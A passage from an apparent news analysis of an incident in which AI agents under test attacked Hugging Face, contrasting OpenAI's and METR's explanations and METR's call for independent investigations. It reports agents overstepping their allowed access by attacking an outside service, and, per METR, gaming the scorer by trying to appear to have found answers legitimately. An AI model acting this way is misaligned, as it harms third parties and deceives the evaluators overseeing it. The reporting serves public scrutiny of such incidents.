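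OpenAI and METR also emphasise different motives for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary motive was to find solutions to the agents' tasks. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. Many could already produce the required answer, but expected the scorer to reject it unless they appeared to have found it legitimately. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers and stopped. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

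Knowing the outcome makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. The scan on 27 June was a less obvious reason to stop the tests than it seems now, because responders had traced it to agents whose job was to practise hacking. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't judge whether the decision to continue was careless or normal.

METR has called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would determine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to give the public and other affected parties the basic facts sooner.
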